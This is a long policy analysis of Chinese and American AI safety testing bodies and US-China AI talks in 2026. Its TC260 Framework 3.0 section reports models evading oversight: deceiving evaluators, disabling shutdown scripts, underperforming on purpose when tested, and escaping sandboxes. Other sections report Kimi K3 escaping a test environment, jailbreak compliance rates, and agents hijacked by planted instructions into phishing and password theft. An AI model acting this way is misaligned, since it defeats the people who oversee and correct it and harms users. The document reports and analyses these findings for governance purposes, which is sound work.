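| Industrial policy | NDRC, industry and science ministries | Much attention to the safety of frontier models |
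| Diplomacy | Foreign Ministry, with Tsinghua's help | Authority over the agencies at home |
| Political authorization | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, through party commissions | One body responsible for bringing them the evidence |

According to the analysis, a divided bureaucracy can waste a moment of political will, because two presidents can agree to cooperate when nobody below them is able to carry it out. This is not a claim that bureaucracy matters more than mistrust.

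For practical purposes, a Chinese testing body would need only two things that it lacks now: dependable access to models before release, and a way to report bad results to an official who will act on them. It would not need the power to block a release, which even the British institute does not have.

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin give much the same diagnosis in a Project Syndicate commentary, which the Slovenian newspaper Delo published in autumn 2026. They write that some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot require a company to open its most advanced models or its internal logs. The two diagnoses are not independent, because Lee works at the Asia Society center that published the roadmap.

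### What a developer already has to do

China's main binding rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that a company may have to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. The regulator can inspect the training data, how workers labeled it, and the algorithms, Zhao said. After launch, the company has to control harmful content, protect users and label what the AI generates.

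Chinese officials can examine how a model was trained, which is more than American officials can demand. But the filing rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only on its own premises seems to fall outside them. A company that posts the weights online may too, because, as Zhao points out, releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service. The rules are therefore weakest for open-weight models, which no one can recall once they are released.

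China's rules also don't put an outside tester in the laboratory while a model is still in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that arrangement for American companies in September 2026. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has proposed nothing similar and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

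In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the policy directs developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. The May policy shows that rival agencies can write a rule together, but deciding which of them gets the laboratory is harder.

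On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry took a different approach and proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a developer would need a license to export a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a recognized leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defenses, escaping a *sandbox* (a sealed test environment), or copying itself.

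The proposal was open for comment for a month, but its requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies beforehand took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. According to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

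The planned export curbs cover open weights, which the filing rules may miss, but only to a limited extent. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government promises automatic licenses for exports involving open-source AI. An official can check a parameter count or a leaderboard without testing the model, but to find out whether a model can break out of a sandbox, somebody has to build the sandbox, put the model in it and watch what happens. If the ban stays in the final list, the Ministry of Commerce will need testers or will have to take the developer's word.

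### Three versions of a safety framework

The most striking official language about dangerous AI comes from TC260, the standards committee guided by the CAC. It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and its descriptions of the risks have become much more specific.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and indirect effects on society. It treated loss of control as an extreme case of the indirect effects, in which an AI develops self-awareness. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this version to a declaration and version 2.0, from September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 covers misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and introduces a way to grade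 risks. It has more than thirty measures for different stages of a model's life, such as a way to return to an earlier version during development.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has started to happen. It describes models that, to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. In examples TC260 attributes to industry reports, some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. The examples also include models that, trying to raise a test score, broke out of isolation into real outside systems, which resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about their own models that summer. The preface adds that AI shows signs of *recursive self-improvement*,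 meaning that it helps improve itself and so speeds up its own progress, and that people should watch whether this outruns their control.

The passage about deceived evaluators is the important one for a testing body. TC260 says that such behavior challenges the validity of safety tests. A model that recognizes a test can pass a one-time check before launch and behave differently afterward. To catch this, testers need time with the model and the skill to disguise their tests. This supports having a standing professional body, although TC260 does not draw that conclusion in the passage.

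Some of the framework's wording comes from Xi. At the 2026 World AI Forum, he called for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American AI safety nonprofit. TC260's fifth principle repeats these four elements. But the framework's general principles also make promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", so a Chinese official can quote it to support either testing or faster development.

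Version 3.0 is guidance that asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao stresses that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to be present. Still, a developer that ignores the framework could have a harder time with its next filing. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

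Geopolitechs suggested in 2025 that this arrangement suits the CAC, which had already written rules for generative AI, was in no hurry to write more, and could keep its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The list of drafters fits that view, since it includes the CAC's own data and technology center, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website. The next question is whether a mandatory standard will include the new risks. TC260 has already dropped long-term risks from one draft standard.

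### Why Beijing might want a central tester

Cyberattacks are the most pressing reason for Beijing to give a safety body this power. In a September 2026 essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay named six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. An official concerned about these risks has reasons unrelated to foreign opinion to want good testers.

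Chinese models are part of the danger. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organizations in fourteen countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke out of a test environment at the British institute, which was embarrassing for Beijing if that was how it learned of the problem.

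The talks with the United States give Beijing another reason to let the body test frontier models. The two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, and a Chinese delegation without testers would have trouble discussing either in any detail. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want each side to pair senior officials with technical experts. National pride is a further reason, because China would need its own measurements to dispute American ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favors exchanges on evaluation methods and red teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington defines, as quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

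The influence of the scientists behind CnAISDA is fairly easy to see in official language, and by 2024 study sessions for party leaders covered AI risk. Their influence is less visible in budgets or powers, and Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy.

### Why it might not

To create a central tester, the leadership would have to choose a single body for the role. If it chose CAICT, the industry ministry would gain a say over every frontier release, and the CAC would presumably object. A body under the CAC would worry the ministries responsible for growth. CnAISDA's network form let the government avoid that choice in 2025, as Singer and colleagues noted, and the reasons for avoiding it remain.

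The older objection is that safety regulation would slow growth. In 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, revived a party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security, and some economic officials warned that too much concern for safety would make China less competitive. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success made them feel strong, but the economy stayed weak, so the cycle gives no clear prediction. The 2026 rules suggest some tightening, but they include automatic licenses.

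Chinese developers have also become short of time and computing power. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late. Few officials will want to delay releases further with a long safety test. The testers would need computing power too, and Lee and Hedlin list evaluators among those who don't have enough.

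Finally, many in Beijing distrust the motives behind calls to slow AI development. When American AI executives made such calls in September, China Daily described a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of fearmongering. This distrust matters less than it seems to, because testing a model is not the same as slowing its development. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also reports that a day later the same spokesman cited Framework 3.0 as evidence of China's seriousness. A testing body might fare well enough in Beijing if its backers present it as a way to keep Chinese AI controllable, but badly if Anthropic appears to have asked for it.

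### Did officials ask laboratories to hold models back?

Lee and Hedlin write that the government sent CAC and NDRC representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss possibly limiting the release of the most advanced models, though their commentary gives no source. If the claim is true, officials were already considering decisions that a testing body would inform.

The closest news report is a July 2026 Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Three people familiar with the discussions said the Ministry of Commerce had led a month of meetings with NDRC officials, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including some that the companies had not yet released. The officials also talked about leaks, theft and who may invest in Chinese start-ups,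 so their main worry seems to have been losing valuable technology to foreigners.

Lee and Hedlin may be describing these meetings loosely, or they may know of later ones. The July meetings are reasonably well documented, and the October export proposal makes them more credible. The only source for the CAC's visits, and for a safety motive behind them, is one sentence in an opinion article.

Developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them in the autumn, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 as open weights in August. Z.ai and Concordia AI are also preparing a scheme that would sort models into green (release in full), yellow (release in stages,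 with access for vetted researchers) and red (wait for a review). Most of this followed the export proposal or other official warnings. Beijing evidently doesn't need a central tester to change what companies release, which weakens the case for building one. But without one, it is less able to check whether companies removed the abilities they say they removed.

### Three possible outcomes

The easiest reform would be to give one or two of CnAISDA's members the power to test models. Asia Society thinks the talks with Washington could force testing into a smaller group of members, which it would welcome. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant skills, and CAICT has a testing service and the backing of a ministry. BAAI would be an awkward choice because it is still on the Entity List. The CAC could probably make this change without a new law, by accepting a named laboratory's test as part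 of a developer's filing. The laboratory would have access to models, and the CAC would keep the power to refuse them. Early signs would be a notice specifying where developers must send a model and how long before release, or new funding for computing power at one institute.

A new agency would be stronger but harder to create. Beijing does create agencies for new technology, such as the National Data Administration, which it set up under the NDRC in 2023 to build a national market for data. But companies with valuable data reportedly resisted that agency's early efforts even to list what they had, and a testing agency would ask companies for their best unreleased models. Lee and Hedlin suggest that China consider something smaller, like the American task force that is reviewing Washington's own role. A decree naming a leader, a budget and a parent body would be the sign that Beijing is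 setting up a new agency. The ministries seem unlikely to give up so much authority without a serious accident involving a Chinese model.

The rules can still become stricter if nothing is reorganized. The CAC would go on handling filings, the Ministry of Commerce would license exports, and TC260 would publish version 4.0 next September with a longer list of dangers. CnAISDA might lose even its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed that year, would displace it, and Framework 3.0 names that organization as a platform for international work. The prediction has not come true yet, as CnAISDA was still hosting foreign delegates in July 2026.

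This last outcome looks the most likely through 2027. Beijing's main steps in 2026 each gave a new duty to developers or a new task to an existing agency, and Asia Society expects even the talks to take at least one to two years to produce a working structure. The second most likely outcome is probably that Beijing empowers a member of CnAISDA. The most important texts still to come are the final export list and the mandatory standard on agents. If either requires tests by a named body rather than by the developer, Beijing will have started to close the gap. In early November an NDRC official said that China intended to build security measures into the development process, which could mean outside testers in the laboratories or another set of guidelines.

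## Is the US institute able to act as a counterpart?

The American institute, called CAISSI since the autumn of 2026, has its own testers, which are what CnAISDA lacks most. It could send them to Shanghai AI Laboratory, and they would understand whatever the Chinese team showed them. But it can't commit the United States to anything, and in 2026 it lost two directors and was ordered to stop publishing its model assessments.

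### No say over releases

CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. Its mandate, which NIST publishes, also includes working on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the institute evaluate advanced models, but Asia Society stresses that these arrangements are voluntary and that the institute does not control releases.

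On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements under which Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws. Within a week the page announcing them had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told the institute to take it down, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Asia Society still listed all three companies in June, so the agreements seem to have survived.

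The institute's weakness was clearest when its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute's director was briefed on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

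The British institute has no power to block a release either, but it appears to have more effect. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. This is only suggestive, since the American institute may have reported some findings privately.

### Two directors and a small budget

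Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026. The White House forced him out four days later, at least partly because of his time at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A Chinese delegation trying to build a working relationship with the institute would have had to start again twice in one year.

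The Associated Press and Transformer give different figures for the US institute's budget, mostly because of a loan. The Associated Press uses the $10 million a year that Congress provides and puts the budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the budget to about $15 million for 2026, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A third figure, $55 million, covers more than the US institute. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* breaks it down and assigns the institute only $10 million.

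The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American one. The American staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but they are trying to check systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

Congress could strengthen the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would raise the institute's budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to propose. It would also order a study of moving the institute out of NIST and write its existing duties into law, making the institute harder for a president to sideline. A more ambitious draft bill would authorize $100 million, but Transformer wrote in July that it had almost no chance in the current Congress.

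### The halt to publishing

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The testing continued. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing research.

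The halt may not have been complete. An evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July. A joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared on 23 July, and guidance on incidents followed in the autumn. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. Nobody has publicly explained which.

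The institute was useful to outsiders partly because, as a civilian body, it could share what it found. That ability matters for any exchange with China, and analysts told the Journal that the sharing was unlikely to continue if the security agencies took more control.

### What the June order gave to the security agencies

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

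The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA administers the tests. The developer of a covered model can give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that officials can judge whether the model would help attackers more than defenders.

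The order gives the government a way to look at models early, but developers can decline. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a license or advance clearance, so the government gained no new power to stop models.

The institute's role is less clear. Asia Society describes the security agencies as leading the process "in coordination with CAISI", as the institute was then called. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had asked a new group to do what the institute was already doing. A White House national-security memo published the same week mentions security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the institute. But Transformer wrote in July that the institute would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The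 institute also keeps its unclassified work on biological and chemical weapons, which the order largely leaves alone because it focuses on cyberattacks.

Secrecy would limit what American officials could tell China about the new tests. They classified the thresholds partly because publishing them might reveal how the United States attacks and defends computer networks. But CnAISDA's founders want international early warning thresholds for dangerous systems, so a Chinese delegation would probably ask about the American ones. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office also declined to give key documents on the framework to an American nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit.

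### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The institute knows Chinese models well because its job under Trump's AI Action Plan includes testing them and publishing the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models led by the most in software engineering and cyber, where the best one solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also matched DeepSeek's general performance at 35 percent lower cost.

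By the following spring the institute was putting models on a single scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model gets an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The institute then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. It converts the abilities into scores for publication.

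DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concluded that the Chinese model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own figures, the model is only about two months behind. The institute got lower results mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One of them is PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of science questions, the scores were much closer, at 90 and 96. The institute says it chose its tests beforehand, which makes it less likely to have picked ones that made DeepSeek look bad.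 It also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The gap looked somewhat smaller in the summer. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model, released in June, to be similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. On cyber tasks, it was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

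A month later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to build *exploits*, programs that take advantage of them. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

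Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the testers had results only a few days before anyone could download the model and keep it. If they had found something alarming, a Chinese colleague who could reach Moonshot quickly would have been very useful.

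### Safety, politics and the limits of the tests

The 2025 report's harshest findings were about safeguards. With a common *jailbreak*, a wording that gets around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Its agents were twelve times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

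GLM-5.2 did better. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. These figures understate the danger, because anyone with the weights can train the models to stop refusing.

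The institute also tests political content. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reported that this earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. These tests are nearly the opposite of BAAI's test for slander against the party. The results may matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but they have little to do with whether a model can help build a weapon.

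The institute's evaluations are fairly careful. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, without which the model would have scored 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reproduced some of the developers' published results to check that it was running the models properly. The institute admits most of the evaluations' weaknesses. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark, and the simulated company network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Small differences in scores also shouldn't carry much weight, because GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on the exploit benchmark in the GLM-5.2 report and 24 percent in the Kimi K3 assessment, with no explanation of the difference.

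The politics around the results is a bigger problem. When the first DeepSeek report appeared, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The later reports are much drier and give Chinese developers credit where they did well, but Chinese officials will remember Lutnick's statement.

### Useful in talks, awkward as a partner

The institute's main advantage in talks with China is that it already knows the models the two sides would discuss. Its testers also share a tool with Chinese testers, having tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 partly with Inspect, British software that Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used. The two teams could usefully start with the disagreement over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind or eight. They would have to leave out private tests such as PortBench, which would lose their value if developers could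 train on them.

The same work makes the institute hard to accept as a neutral partner. It ranks Chinese models for a government that wants them to lose, and its mandate requires it to look for backdoors in them. Asia Society considers the institute indispensable to any serious discussion of model evaluation but "politically awkward" as a formal diplomatic counterpart. As of June 2026, American officials, including those from the institute, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community.

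Access to models also creates suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it, which can sound to Washington like an attempt to obtain American technology. The US institute's close work with American developers can convince Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state. Inviting the British institute to a first exchange might ease this suspicion a little, since it has already put its name to one of the assessments.

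### Who else could sit opposite Chinese experts

The United States has other candidates, most of them stronger in authority than in testing:

| American body | What it could bring | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Years of classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Most of the details are secret |
| National Security Agency | Cyber expertise and great influence in government | An intelligence agency is an unlikely guest at early meetings |
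| Treasury | Bessent, who leads the trade talks and has the president's confidence | A small staff with little background in AI |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Experience with escalation and strategic stability | Arms control fits commercial software poorly |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | A leading part in writing the June order | Its work centers on defending networks |
| Super Intelligence Force | A direct line to Trump and Wiles | Its task is to keep America in the lead |

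The Energy Department is the most promising of these for a narrow technical exchange. According to Asia Society, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories are the only parts of the government that regularly run classified tests of frontier models. Since April 2024 they have checked Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for anything that would help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. They also worked with Anthropic to develop *classifiers*, filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic's competitors are learning the method through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

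American officials couldn't show the secret tests to Chinese scientists. But if they can share a method with several private companies, they can presumably describe some of it without revealing secrets. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to reach terrorists or other countries. Cyberattacks would be harder, given American complaints about Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure.

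The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has more authority than CAISSI but less technical expertise. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They could get an answer from the president, but they would need someone else to explain a test result. A delegation that paired one of them with people from CAISSI would come closest to combining expertise and authority.

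### Closer to the White House

The US institute may already be loosely paired with a White House office. In November 2026, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked institute officials to report informally to one of its offices. Neither the office nor the exact arrangement is public. The institute formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

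Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. Others think being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

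The British experience somewhat supports the optimists. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former AI chief at the country's communications intelligence agency became its interim director in 2025. The institute's closeness to power seems to have increased its influence without stopping it from doing good technical work.

In the United States, the evidence so far favors the critics. Before anyone reported the new arrangement, the White House had removed one director, had a page about testing agreements taken down and halted the public assessments. The extra money has not appeared yet. Companies promised in a September accord to hire independent auditors, but IANS, an Indian news agency, notes that the one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks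 what government testing is for if companies rely on their own evaluators.

White House control could help or hinder an exchange with China, though. A warning from Chinese testers might get attention faster if CAISSI could take it straight to the president's staff. But if the White House also decides what CAISSI may disclose, American testers could meet their Chinese colleagues and be unable to discuss their own results.

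## What have the two governments agreed on, and what do they keep out of the talks?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on little about AI, and most of what they have agreed on is to communicate with each other. Both have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both also say they will hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. American officials announced more than this around each of the 2026 summits, but China has not confirmed most of the additions.

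| 2026 summit | Both sides confirm | Only the American side says | Only the Chinese side says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They will hold a dialogue on AI | It will set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors | It should help AI serve human civilization |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, an incident channel, and another exchange in November | Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | The United Nations should have a central role in governing AI |
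| Shenzhen, November | They want to work together on AI safety | Humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes | AI in general must always stay under human control |

### Geneva, Lima and the lapse

The Biden administration held official talks with China on military uses of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The delegates ended up discussing politics and trade, and gave the risks of AI less attention than they should have.

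The mismatch may have been more than bad planning. If Beijing treats a meeting as diplomacy, it will naturally send diplomats. Or China may have wanted to talk about trade and chosen its delegation for that purpose. The second explanation would be worse for later talks, since better planning wouldn't fix the problem.

That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the statement as a model for future understandings. They point out that each government thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons and would have kept to it whatever the other did, so the two sides only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. Because neither side gave anything up, the statement is little evidence of whether either would accept a restraint it disliked. But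 it is better documented than some of the later claims, since both leaders affirmed the same sentence.

The official talks then lapsed. When Trump met Xi in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public.

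### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Wall Street Journal had reported a week earlier that the two governments were considering talks on AI, according to the publication Domino Theory. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking." He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models.

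On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the governments, but he gave no details of how it would work. He said its purpose was to help AI contribute to the progress of human civilization and the common welfare of the international community. That is closer to an ideal than the fairly specific security problem Bessent had described.

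Specialists disagreed about how much this was worth. The introduction to DigiChina's essay collection *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University (2026) published a more optimistic assessment, which said the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Relations between the two countries were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American sanctions on Chinese satellite and oil companies, and a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale.

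### Washington in September

The dialogue began in the trade talks. On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese negotiators met for their eighth round of economic consultations and also discussed AI. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive, the usual language for such meetings.

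*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that the AI session was chaired jointly by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had passed on a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and worried that this would make the first meeting too political. He Lifeng is a less surprising choice, but he doesn't resolve their concern, since both chairmen have political authority and neither runs an organization that tests models.

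The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The presidents approved a broader version a few days later. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and a next exchange by November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed all of this the following day as part of an eight-point consensus. The two statements, both presented in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, differ mainly in the name of the dialogue, which China calls the China-US AI Dialogue.

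There was a small dispute about that name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply was polite but did not accept the term, and China has gone on saying "AI". The dispute shows that an American summary can present Chinese courtesy as consent, which is a reason for caution about the more serious claims that followed in November.

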